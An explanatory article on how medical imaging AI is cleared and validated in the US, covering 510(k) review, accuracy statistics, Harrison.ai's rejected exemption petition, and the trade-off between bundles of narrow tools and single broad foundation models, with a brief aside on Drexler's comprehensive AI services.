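# Validating Many Narrow Medical AI Tools or One General System

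## How an imaging AI tool is cleared and what validating it means

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and similar images and passes its findings to a doctor. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this software as a medical device, so a maker needs the agency's authorisation before selling it. Most products on sale do one narrow job, such as looking for bleeding in the brain. A hospital that wants to check for many conditions can buy many of these products and run them together, or buy one broader system. Either way, somebody has to validate the software, which means showing with evidence that it is accurate enough for its job, and somebody has to monitor it once doctors rely on it. How hard those two tasks are depends a good deal on which option the hospital chooses.

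### One scan, three arrangements

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with severe abdominal pain and has a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. A radiologist will read the scan regardless of the hospital's software. But the hospital wants software to check it first for eleven urgent conditions, including appendicitis, a bowel obstruction, a kidney stone that blocks the flow of urine and an injured spleen, so that a scan showing one of them can be moved up the queue.

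It could run eleven narrow tools. A narrow tool is AI software cleared for one finding or one measurement. Each of the eleven would give a yes or no for its own condition and ignore everything else on the scan. Tools run side by side like this form a bundle. They often come from different makers, and then each has its own clearance, accuracy figures and update schedule.

The hospital could instead run one multi-finding model, a single product cleared for a fixed list of findings, with a separate yes-or-no output for each. Aidoc, a company in Tel Aviv, received clearance in January 2026 for a model that covers all eleven conditions on this scan. Its eleven flags, each on or off, allow only 2,048 possible combinations.

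The last possibility is an open-ended system, which writes free text or answers any question. Here it would draft the radiologist's report, which might describe the appendix, compare the liver with last year's scan and mention a nodule at the base of the lung that nobody asked about. Nobody can list all its possible outputs beforehand, and FDA staff have noted that such products may also give different outputs for the same input. American hospitals cannot yet buy one as an authorised device. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the FDA had authorised no device built on generative AI, meaning models that produce new text or images. The nearest candidates draft reports on chest X-rays. Aidoc's First Read received a "breakthrough" designation in June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That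 Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), and a competitor announced the same status for its own report-drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a product priority in the FDA's review but does not permit its sale.

Descriptions of all three arrangements use the term "foundation model", which causes some confusion. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt, or fine-tune, to particular tasks. The term describes how a product was built, so a buyer can't tell from it how much the product covers. Aidoc sells both the eleven-finding model and a tool that looks only for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. In the documents that the FDA (2026) published on the eleven-finding model, Aidoc describes both products as locked algorithms fine-tuned from a foundation model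 ("locked" means that the software does not keep learning in use). Harrison.ai's open-ended report-drafting software is also built on a foundation model.

### The 510(k) route

Most imaging AI reaches American hospitals through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the federal law on food, drugs and devices. The maker first states the software's indication, which is the condition, patients and type of scan for which it wants to sell the software. Aidoc's aortic dissection tool is indicated for CT scans of the chest, abdomen or both, taken with contrast dye, in patients aged 18 or over. A hospital that used it on scans without contrast, or on children, would be using it outside its indication and could not rely on the accuracy figures behind the clearance.

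Next the maker names a predicate device, a product already legally on the American market, and argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The maker builds this argument and the FDA reviews it, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device rules. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have either the same technological characteristics or differences that "do not raise different questions of ...", an FDA phrase quoted in *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide to the public record by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Devices for different diseases can have the same intended use. The aortic dissection tool served as the predicate for the eleven-finding abdominal model, although the two have no disease in common, because both exist to move urgent scans up the queue.

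The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* calls the 510(k) standard "comparative". By contrast, it says, premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any other product. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, that device can become the predicate for later 510(k)s.

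The comparison still needs data. The FDA asks makers to describe their tests and results in reasonable detail and to show that the tests are relevant to the intended use. For imaging AI, this usually means running the finished software on scans whose true findings experts have already established. In *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, Carey reports the FDA's account of one category of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software over several years. The agency had put every submission it eventually cleared on hold at some point, each time partly because of problems with the performance testing, and many of these submissions came from makers who had been through the process before.

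If the argument and the data satisfy the reviewers, the FDA issues a letter finding the device substantially equivalent. The FDA aims to spend no more than 90 days on its own review. Including the time makers spend answering questions, the median time from submission to clearance for AI devices in 2025 was 142 days, according to IntuitionLabs. The eleven-finding model took 112 days, based on the dates in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. Its database entry also shows whether the FDA authorised a change control plan, which lets a maker carry out listed updates without a new submission, and links to a public summary of the evidence. That summary is most of the evidence available to anyone outside the company and the FDA, and the FDA warns that such summaries leave out most of the information a maker may submit.

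The FDA keeps a list of the AI devices it has authorised. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on 17 September 2026, of which 1,230, or 76%, were in radiology. Cardiovascular devices came second with 154. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval, so the common phrase "FDA-approved AI" is strictly correct only for those 21. The total is a minimum because the FDA compiles the list by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms, which it says does not give a comprehensive result, and because the September version includes decisions only up to 29 June. A listing also does not imply that a device went through a clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined the 1,357 devices counted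 up to 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 of them to registered prospective trials.

In Europe, a maker needs a CE mark instead. For most diagnostic software, an independent certification company, called a notified body, checks the product against European law, and the product does not have to match a predicate. This process can permit more than anything described above. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that the company Vara obtained a certificate in September 2026 for software that issues reports on normal breast-screening exams in 32 European countries without a radiologist's direct review.

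### Triage, detection and diagnosis

An indication also fixes what the software may do with a finding, and the FDA sorts imaging AI into types on that basis.

A triage tool flags scans with a suspected urgent finding so that a doctor opens them sooner, and it leaves the other scans in their original order. Aidoc's triage products send a small preview image with a caption warning that it is for prioritisation only, and the doctor must diagnose from the full scan. If the tool misses a case, the patient waits as long as they would have without it, provided radiologists still read the unflagged scans with their usual care.

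Detection software marks suspicious areas on an image. For example, DeepHealth's chest X-ray product, which the FDA cleared in September 2026, finds and localises suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Diagnostic software assesses a spot the doctor has already picked out, for instance by scoring how suspicious a breast lump looks. Some products do both, and the FDA regulates these as a separate type.

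In April 2026, the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai to conditionally exempt several of these types from 510(k) review, partly because, according to Carey, a test suited to a detection tool does not suit a diagnostic one. Testing a detection tool means measuring how many lesions it finds unprompted and how many false marks it leaves on each scan. A diagnostic tool is given the lesion, so the test must measure how well its score separates cancers from harmless lumps. Sensitivity can also mean different things for different tools. A triage tool with a sensitivity of 97% per scan flagged 97% of the scans that contained the finding, but it may not have located the finding correctly on any of them.

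### Accuracy, through one worked case

Sensitivity is how often the tool flags a scan that has the finding, and specificity is how often it leaves a scan unflagged when the finding is absent. As an example, a tool with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 98% is run on 10,000 scans, looking for a finding present in 1% of scans.

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
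| Flagged | 97 | 198 | 295 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 9,702 | 9,705 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The tool catches 97 of the 100 real cases. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 scans without the finding, which makes 198 false alarms. Of its 295 flags, then, 97 are right: 33%, or about one in three. This share is the positive predictive value, and it is the figure a radiologist experiences, because the radiologist sees flags and has to open each one. In general,

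```
                               sensitivity × prevalence
PPV = ---------------------------------------------------------------------
      sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)
```

where prevalence is the share of scans that have the finding. Nothing about the software needs to change for the result to move. If 10% of scans had the finding, the same tool's flags would be right 84% of the time.

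Positive predictive value depends on how common a finding is, so a value calculated from a clearance test can mislead readers about how a tool will perform in practice. Makers tend to test on collections of scans in which the finding is far more common than it is in practice. Aidoc tested its appendicitis tool on 280 scans, 141 of which showed appendicitis, and found a sensitivity of 97.9% and a specificity of 97.8%. Those figures imply 138 correct flags and 3 false ones, a positive predictive value of 98%. In a hospital where one scan in a hundred showed appendicitis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 31%. Including so many positive scans is reasonable, since a random sample of 280 scans from that hospital would contain about three cases of appendicitis, too few to measure sensitivity.

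The results of a small test also depend partly on chance, and a confidence interval shows how much. If testers drew many fresh samples of the same size and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the appendicitis test, the interval is 93.9% to 99.6% for sensitivity and 93.8% to 99.6% for specificity. Those ranges leave a lot of uncertainty when a finding appears in only 1% of scans. With specificity at the bottom of its interval, 10,000 scans would produce about 614 false alarms, and roughly one flag in seven would be right. At the top, there would be about 40 false alarms, and seven flags in ten would be right. A radiologist would regard those as two quite different products, and the test is too small to show which one the tool is. The interval also accounts only for chance in sampling, not for differences between the test scans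 and the ones a particular hospital produces.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold the maker chooses. A model typically computes a score for each scan and flags the scan if its score is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. At the most sensitive of the alternative settings that Aidoc tested for appendicitis, sensitivity rises to 99.3% and specificity falls to 88.5%. In 10,000 scans with a 1% prevalence, that setting would catch one or two more cases of appendicitis and raise about 900 more false alarms. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with the finding than to a randomly chosen scan without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. A model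 with a high AUC can still have a badly chosen threshold, so AUC cannot replace the other figures.

### What counts as validation

These measures can come from quite different tests, and "validated" may refer to any of them. In internal validation, developers test the model on scans held back from training but taken at the hospitals that supplied the training data. The training data therefore already reflects those hospitals' scanners, imaging habits and mix of patients. External validation uses patients from places that supplied no training data, so it is a better guide to how the model will perform somewhere new. In local validation, a hospital tests the model on its own patients and scanners, before or during use.

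Readers of public documents cannot always tell the first two apart. Aidoc states that the test cases for its eleven-finding model were "all distinct in time or center" from the training cases. Because of the "or", a later scan from a hospital that also supplied training scans would qualify. Testing on later scans guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it is not external validation.

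Each of these tests needs a reference standard, which is an agreed answer for each scan that the software's output can be compared with. Aidoc used the judgement of three senior radiologists. Ordinary use of a tool does not provide such answers, which is one reason a hospital cannot just install the software and see how well it works. Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective, either by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA disagreed, replying that a patient's true disease state may not be known until after a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a doctor often cannot tell whether an alarm is true or false without a biopsy.

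Standalone testing compares the software's output with the reference standard, without involving doctors. A reader study has doctors interpret the same cases with and without the software and measures the change in their performance. Good standalone results do not guarantee that doctors will perform better with the software. A tool with 97% sensitivity adds nothing if radiologists already catch everything it flags, and it can do harm if they read the scans it passes less carefully. For triage software, standalone tests and measurements of how quickly alerts arrive cover much of what matters, and Aidoc's eleven-finding submission relied on tests of this kind. Detection and diagnostic software is meant to change doctors' conclusions, so the more important question is whether it improves them, which standalone tests do not measure.

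There is still no agreement on who should do the local part. Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at NYU Grossman School of Medicine, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres like NYU's put AI tools through a lot of internal scrutiny. Owens thinks hospitals should vet the tools they buy. Keeping those tools accurate over the years is the vendor's job, Owens said, but "that's not always happening".

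## The case for many narrow tools, each certified

To measure how often software is wrong, its maker first has to decide what counts as wrong. That decision is fairly easy for a narrow tool, and most of the case for narrow tools follows from this. Testing an appendicitis tool requires a reference standard only for appendicitis. The right standard varies by condition. Senior radiologists can agree on whether a scan shows a blocked bowel, but a suspicious breast lump often needs a biopsy. With only one condition to test, the maker can pick the method that suits it, and the FDA's reviewers have one choice to check.

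The maker can also calculate beforehand how large the test has to be. If the tool's sensitivity is p and the test includes n scans that show the finding, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly this far on either side of the result:

```
1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

Measuring a sensitivity of 95% to within four percentage points takes about 114 scans that show the finding. Measuring eleven findings that precisely takes about 1,250 scans, or fewer if some show two findings at once. The total is the same for eleven products as for one product with eleven outputs, so narrow tools don't reduce the number of scans needed, but they do make a bad result harder to hide. The maker of a broad system could publish an average accuracy across all its findings, in which good performance on common conditions masks poor performance on rare ones. A company that sells only an appendicitis tool has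 no other findings to include in an average.

An error in one narrow tool also tends not to affect the others. Suppose an update triples the false alarms from a hospital's appendicitis tool. Radiologists lose time, and probably some faith in the tool, but separate software flags kidney stones and is unaffected. The hospital can switch off the appendicitis tool and keep the other ten running. After retraining it, the maker has to retest only that tool. Retraining a single model that uses the same internal components for eleven findings could change all eleven outputs, so a careful maker would have to retest every one.

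A narrow tool can still fail to help patients. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of older detection software for mammograms. In a large study of screening in ordinary practice, radiologists who used it had no better sensitivity or specificity, and found no more cancers, than those who did not. Because the software had a single, well-defined task, researchers could compare readings with and without it and get a clear answer about whether it helped.

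### Drexler's general version

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) makes a much broader argument for bounded tools in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers had usually pictured superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, as a single agent that plans its actions to achieve its goals. Drexler starts instead from what AI developers produce, which is systems that perform tasks for people, or services. AI research is itself a collection of tasks, so AI services can gradually take over the work of building new services as people need them. In time, the collection of services could do whatever a general agent could do, without anyone having built such an agent.

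Drexler calls this model "comprehensive AI services". In an earlier talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". The model still includes agents, but as one kind of product among many. Its safety appeal is much the same as in radiology, because people can specify what a bounded service should deliver, test whether it does, and replace it if it doesn't.

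In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, the AI researcher Richard Ngo remained sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions. He accepted that AI services would surpass people in many areas before any single system did, but he thought Drexler underestimated how far the services would converge into something like one goal-directed agent. For example, developing a cancer drug involves thousands of linked decisions about what to try next, and somebody has to connect the services that carry out the steps. People would slow the project down if they did this themselves, but an AI system doing it for them would be pursuing a broad goal over a long period, which is close to what Drexler's model was supposed to avoid. Ngo also suggested that the model might describe an early stage of AI development well but fit less well once AI becomes truly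 dangerous.

Other critics argue that an owner who just wants profit would pay a great deal for an agent that earns money with little supervision, however good the bounded services are. They also argue that a developer who builds one service can assume that someone else is responsible for the safety of the whole collection.

Only part of this debate applies to hospitals. Even an open-ended report-drafting system is a service in Drexler's sense, since it takes a scan, writes a draft and stops. His argument therefore counts against a single autonomous agent much more than against a single broad model. It supports narrow imaging tools only insofar as it shows how adding bounded parts can produce wide coverage. The objections about convergence and responsibility have closer counterparts in radiology, where several companies want to merge many findings into one product, and one of them took its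 case to the FDA.

### What Harrison.ai asked for

Harrison.ai, an Australian company, sells imaging AI in more than 40 countries. Its chest X-ray software can identify 124 findings outside the United States but is authorised for only five there, according to Dreyer and Hillis, two Massachusetts General Hospital doctors with ties to the company, in RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026). Harrison.ai blamed American rules for gaps like this in an October 2025 petition to the FDA, which Carey covers in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The company argued that makers often cut their products down for the US market and seek clearance for a few narrow tasks.

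The petition asked the FDA to let a maker with one clearance launch similar products without a new 510(k). It covered triage, detection and diagnostic software. These categories make up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*. Under the terms in the FDA's Federal Register notice (2025), a triage clearance would exempt only the maker's later triage tools, while a clearance for detection or diagnostic software would exempt later products of both kinds. A company cleared to mark nodules on chest X-rays could then sell software that scores breast lumps for cancer.

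In return, the maker would take on new duties after the sale. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 radiologists and related specialists, listed them in its comment on the petition. The maker would have to monitor the product's performance, let hospitals export its results, put the instructions inside the software, and sell only to sites that train their users. Existing rules on design and quality would still apply, and any maker could keep using the ordinary 510(k) route.

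Congress has given the FDA the power to grant exemptions of this kind. This software belongs to class II, the middle of three risk classes, and for class II devices the agency may drop the 510(k) requirement if it decides that a submission is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. It generally considers these factors:

- whether the type of device has a significant history of false claims or inherent risks
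- whether the characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established
- whether users would readily notice a change that affects safety before it caused harm, or else whether such a change would not materially raise the risk to patients
- whether changes would be unlikely to move the device into another risk class

The law also sets a deadline. If the FDA does not respond within 180 days, the petitioner gets the exemption by default.

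A similar proposal failed in 2021. That January, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the US health department proposed ending 510(k) review for a range of imaging AI. The Biden administration withdrew the proposal in April because it lacked adequate scientific support, as AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reported. One weakness was that the proposal judged safety from an FDA database of adverse events, and hospitals and manufacturers may leave many problems unreported.

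In 2025, much of what makers stood to gain from an exemption was freedom to choose how they tested their software. For detection and diagnostic software, the FDA commonly recommends a reader study with several doctors and many cases. The regulations require evidence that doctors perform better with the software, but they don't require that type of study, as the American College of Radiology pointed out. If makers didn't have to file a submission, they could choose a cheaper method, and the college expected makers of multi-finding products to benefit most. In a passage of its petition quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, Harrison.ai likewise wrote that makers might run studies that test many findings together because these better reflect clinical practice.

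### The comments

Most of the 48 comments the FDA received opposed the petition, but two other makers supported it. Lunit wrote that when an experienced company repeats the 510(k) process for each new type of lesion, safety improves less and less while costs rise sharply. Quibim complained that the process had split the American market into single-finding tools, although radiologists look for many things at once. A third maker, RevealDx, wanted the FDA to reject the petition entirely, partly because nobody has established how well monitoring these products after sale works. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, told the FDA that the existing process filters out algorithms that could harm patients.

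The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) came closest to stating the case for certifying each use separately. It argued that a company's success with mammograms doesn't guarantee that its lung nodule software will work, because the patients, the images, and the physics that produces the images all differ. Each new use has its own ways of failing, and only testing for that use will reveal them.

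The petition also relied on monitoring to catch problems missed because there was no review. In STAT's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026), Gary Weissman, who studies clinical AI regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, called the monitoring infrastructure at the FDA and in health systems "woefully insufficient."

The American College of Radiology neither endorsed the petition nor asked the FDA to refuse it. It passed on its members' worries, including their view that one clearance does not prove a company competent across different body areas and types of scan. If the FDA granted an exemption, the college wanted it limited to companies whose earlier clearance was relevant to the new product. Experience with chest CT could count towards a tool for abdominal CT, but experience with two-dimensional chest X-rays should not count towards three-dimensional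 chest CT. The college also said that a clearance for a narrow tool should not let a company skip review of a product built on a general-purpose foundation model, unless that product did a similarly narrow task. It feared that without such limits, companies might seek an easy clearance just to escape review of harder products. It also wanted exempt devices to report to an independent national registry, and a public summary of each device to replace the lost 510(k) summary.

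The college leaned towards Harrison.ai's position on reader studies. It suggested that the FDA could rely on the software's standalone accuracy if the only users were doctors who can interpret the images unaided. That would save makers a good deal of money, but nobody would have tested whether the software helps those doctors.

### The refusal

The FDA denied the petition in a 16-page letter dated 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the 180 days ran out. It argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the agency had no legal power to grant it (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

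The main dispute was over what a past clearance proves. Carey reports that the FDA saw a clearance as a judgement about one device compared with one predicate. It may not show that the maker is proficient even in the processes behind that device. It also does not show that the maker would follow the same processes next time, or that they would suit a different product.

The FDA added that much of the work for one indication may not carry over to another. Developers need people who understand how doctors will use the tool and how it could harm patients. They also need a suitable reference standard and a protocol for collecting a sufficiently large and representative set of scans. A company that moved from lung nodules to breast cancer might have to redo all of this.

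The agency also cited the category of software in which it had put every submission on hold before clearing it, partly because of concerns about its testing. If getting one product cleared taught a company how to test the next one properly, experienced makers should have avoided those holds.

On monitoring, the FDA objected that each maker would decide what its risks required, instead of the FDA reviewing them. Harrison.ai had pointed out that few adverse events involved these types of device. The agency answered that failures such as false positives do not appear in adverse-event records, and that its own reviews may be one reason the numbers are low, according to Aguilar (2026) in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*. Aguilar also notes that the new head of the FDA's digital health centre previously worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary.

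The FDA refused to let a company's record on one product replace a review of the next. This is consistent with its clearance of Aidoc's eleven-finding model, whose predicate was a tool for a different disease. The predicate only let Aidoc use the 510(k) route, and the company still had to submit test results for the new model. The clearance also shows that the FDA does not require a separate product for each finding.

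### The reply on cost and delay

Harrison.ai responded in a blog post, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, that if every submission is put on hold, including those from experienced makers, then perhaps the FDA's expectations need another look. The record of holds fits both sides' interpretations, since a hold might mean that reviewers found the product inaccurate or that they wanted an analysis the maker could supply within a week. Readers would need to know what changed between each hold and the clearance that followed to tell which was more common. Harrison.ai has asked the FDA to track how often makers remove findings or narrow their indications in response to the agency's feedback, which would provide part of that information.

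The wait for any one product is not especially long. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a consultancy's count, puts the median for traditional 510(k)s at 170.5 days from receipt to decision. But a company with a broad product has to repeat the process. Harrison.ai obtained its first American clearance in 2022, and by the time of its reply it had nine, covering 13 indications on chest X-rays and brain CT. At roughly three indications a year, 124 findings would take about 40 years. That projection is crude, because one submission can cover several findings and a company can file several at once, but it helps explain why Harrison.ai calls the evidence standard "structurally mismatched" with its technology.

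The petition's complaint about cost is mainly about reader studies, which it describes as expensive and often unlike real practice. It asks the FDA to accept standalone tests as the main evidence, give more weight to data from other countries, and count saving doctors time as a benefit in its own right. The FDA had suggested change control plans as a way to achieve some of what the petition sought. Harrison.ai replied that these plans, as the FDA now runs them, do not solve the problem of how much evidence a multi-finding product needs to reach the market.

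Delay could harm patients as well as companies. Harrison.ai gives the example of rural American hospitals, where a chest X-ray taken at night may wait a long time for a radiologist and software could flag a suspected cancer sooner. But the comparison between 124 findings and five shows only what companies may sell, not whether patients in Sydney or London fare better because software checks their X-rays for 124 findings. Without evidence on patient outcomes, it is hard to say whether the FDA's caution harms patients more than it protects them.

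### Certified tools in an untested combination

Even if every tool a hospital buys has passed a sound test of its own, the hospital has no evidence about how the tools perform together. RSNA raised this problem in its comment. Tools from different vendors can affect one another through the shared workflow in ways that no single vendor can see.

For example, when eleven triage tools feed the same reading queue, several scans may be flagged for first place at once, and each flag then saves less time than it would if only one tool were running. Radiologists may also respond differently to three alerts about one patient than to a single alert, and false alarms add up across the tools. A maker that tests its product in isolation will not see any of this. No maker is responsible for testing the full set, because the hospital put it together and no company sells it.

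The work therefore falls to the hospital. The American College of Radiology says American radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large institutions may be able to cover the cost, but the college expects most practices, especially small ones, to rely on the makers' assurances, and each maker can vouch only for its own tool.

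## The case for one broad system

A hospital that buys one broad system doesn't have to assemble anything itself, and a single maker answers for all of the output. Moor, Banerjee and colleagues made an early case for such systems in *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (Nature, 2023). The FDA had by then authorised more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for only one or two narrow tasks, and they predicted that "generalist" models would largely replace such tools. A generalist model would be open-ended. A doctor would give it a task in ordinary language, for example by asking how thick the gallbladder wall is on an ultrasound scan, and the model would carry it out without retraining. It would accept images, laboratory results and notes in any combination.

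Siddhant Dogra of NYU Langone Health and colleagues applied the argument to radiology departments in a September 2025 commentary. Carey reports in *Experts propose generalist radiology AI framework* that they want software that supports the whole job of reading a scan, including detection, measurement, comparison with earlier scans and the choice between possible diagnoses.

Some of the people making this case also sell broad systems. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School co-wrote both articles and co-founded a2z Radiology AI. In November 2025, the company received FDA clearance for a device that flags seven urgent findings on abdominal and pelvic CT scans (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage*, 2025). Aidoc and Harrison.ai make the same case for their own products. Harrison.ai's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) sorts radiology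 foundation models into five tiers and puts the company's two models in the top tier.

Proponents of one broad system make four arguments, about coverage, learning, consistency and paperwork. Each gives a hospital a reason to prefer such a system, but one that is easier to install may still be no easier to validate.

### Findings that no tool covers

Narrow tools have left most of a radiologist's work untouched. Rezazade Mehrizi, van Ooijen and Homan (2020), in *Applications of artificial intelligence (AI) in diagnostic radiology*, counted 269 applications from 99 companies and found that most were narrow in task, type of scan and body region. Five years later, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer accounted for about 60% of models but only a minority of American imaging, and few products covered the spine or the thyroid.

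American hospitals perform more than 20 million CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis a year. According to a2z, five of the seven conditions its system was cleared for had no AI triage tool on the US market at the time, so no hospital could have bought a bundle that covered them. Aidoc now offers 14 conditions in one workflow, eleven of them added in January 2026. *Super-Generalist* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a research model on 54 diseases in 15 parts of the body visible on abdominal CT. Even if all 14 of Aidoc's conditions were among those 54, its workflow would cover only about a quarter of them.

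That fraction is a rough guide. Triage tools look for emergencies, and much of what radiologists report, such as a harmless kidney cyst, doesn't need urgent review. But the research benchmark includes only 54 diseases, and a radiologist may report many more. The gap is wider on chest X-rays, if Harrison.ai's 124 findings abroad and five in the United States are typical.

Nobody has validated a bundle of narrow tools on the findings it leaves out, but doctors don't rely on it for those findings. A radiologist with an appendicitis tool knows that it doesn't check the pancreas. If a broad system doesn't mention the pancreas, the pancreas may look normal, or the maker may never have tested the system on pancreatic disease. Doctors may assume that the pancreas looks normal. Works in Progress describes a 2004 trial in which breast-screening specialists read mammograms with computer prompts and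 found barely half of the cancers, while a second group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. The difference was largest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark.

Broad coverage makes validation easier only if the maker has tested the system on every finding it appears to cover and tells users which findings it doesn't cover. A hospital would then have evidence on findings for which it could never have bought a separate tool. Without that testing, gaps in the evidence remain and are harder to notice.

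### Learning rare findings from common ones

A developer building a tool for a rare condition may have only a few dozen scans that show it, too few to train a model from scratch. A model already trained on millions of other scans has internal features that distinguish organs, fluid, air and ordinary anatomical variation, so the developer needs the rare scans only to adapt those features. Moor and colleagues expected generalist models to handle tasks with little data in this way, by drawing on related problems.

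A study by Zhang and colleagues, led mostly by researchers at Alibaba's research academy, provides some direct evidence. They began with a broad model trained on CT scans and their written reports, then added scans on which experts had outlined tumours of the colon, liver, pancreas and stomach. The average AUC for those four tumours rose from 75.1% to 81.6%. For other localised lesions, which the experts had not outlined, it rose by a similar amount, from 74.9% to 81.7%. Further design changes raised the AUC for these other lesions to 89.2%.

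However, a hospital that buys a narrow tool can also benefit from shared training. Aidoc, for example, fine-tuned its aortic dissection tool from a foundation model.

Shared learning also helps developers more than testers, because it reduces the number of examples needed to train the model on a condition but not the number needed to test it. Suppose 20 scans of a rare condition are enough to adapt the model, and testers have another 20. If the true sensitivity is 95%, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly ten percentage points either side of the result.

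Testers could check a sample of findings and infer accuracy on the rest only if accuracy on common findings reliably predicted accuracy on rare ones. Current results give little support for that. The finished model in *Super-Generalist* has an average AUC of 90.1% across 54 diseases, but its AUC is 97.2% for diseases of the oesophagus and only 82.9% for those of the adrenal glands.

### Broad and specialist models on the same scans

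If shared learning works as its supporters expect, a broad model should match or beat narrow models on the same scans. Researchers have run several such comparisons, and the results depend heavily on each model's training data.

*A Generalist Learner for Multifaceted Medical Image Interpretation* (Zhou, Adithan and colleagues, 2024), which Rajpurkar also co-authored, found that a broad model usually did better than models built for individual tasks. The broad model, MedVersa, was trained on 11 tasks involving chest X-rays, CT scans and skin images. In classifying 33 conditions on chest X-rays, it had an average F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.615, compared with 0.580 for the specialist model. MedVersa scored higher on 29 of the 33 conditions. When the models also had to locate the conditions, it scored higher than a standard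 object detector on 27 of 33, with an average of 0.303 compared with 0.278. It did about as well as nnU-Net, a widely used method that trains a separate model for each dataset, at outlining organs in the abdomen.

The reference standard for those chest X-ray scores is weak, because software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. MedVersa also beat the same specialist on a separate set of Stanford X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. But the specialist was a general method for classifying chest X-rays, so the comparison doesn't show how one broad model would perform against 33 narrow tools.

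Zhang and colleagues came closer to that comparison. They tested four nnU-Net models, each built for one tumour, against seven broad models on two collections of abdominal CT scans. The table gives average AUC for the four tumours.

| Model | Scans with written reports | Scans with outlined tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Four specialists, one per tumour | 80.0% | 94.7% |
| Best broad model trained without tumour outlines | 81.8% | 76.6% |
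| Broad model trained with tumour outlines as well | 93.7% | 96.1% |

The specialists beat the best purely broad model by 18 points on the collection with outlined tumours, which they had trained on. That lead disappeared on the scans with written reports, the kind of data the broad models had trained on. Each type of model did better on the kind of data it had trained on, so the first two rows reflect training data as much as breadth. Results also varied widely by tumour. On the scans with reports, the best purely broad model scored 94.7% for the pancreas, compared with the specialist's 78.6%, but only 64.5% for the liver, compared with 79.5%. The model in the last row trained on both kinds of data and beat the specialists on both collections. This is the strongest result here for a broad system, but it depended on the same laborious outlining that specialists need.

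Earlier broad models did less well in a larger comparison, *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026), which trained two new foundation models on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes and evaluated them on 108 datasets. It tested the outlining of organs and lesions on 34 datasets using the Dice score, which measures how much the model's outline overlaps with the expert's. None of the earlier foundation models beat nnU-Net trained from scratch on each dataset, but the better of the two new models beat it by 1.9 points out of 100. Shared training helped more with classification, where the other new model gained 8.3 AUC points over training from scratch.

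For most of these tasks, the team fine-tuned its two foundation models separately for each dataset, so it was in effect testing a set of narrow models built from shared ones. One of the two foundation models was better at drawing precise outlines, and the other was better at tasks that depend on the whole scan. Harsy and colleagues concluded that performance does not come from "a single universal model". Their results are good evidence for shared training, but they do little to support a single product.

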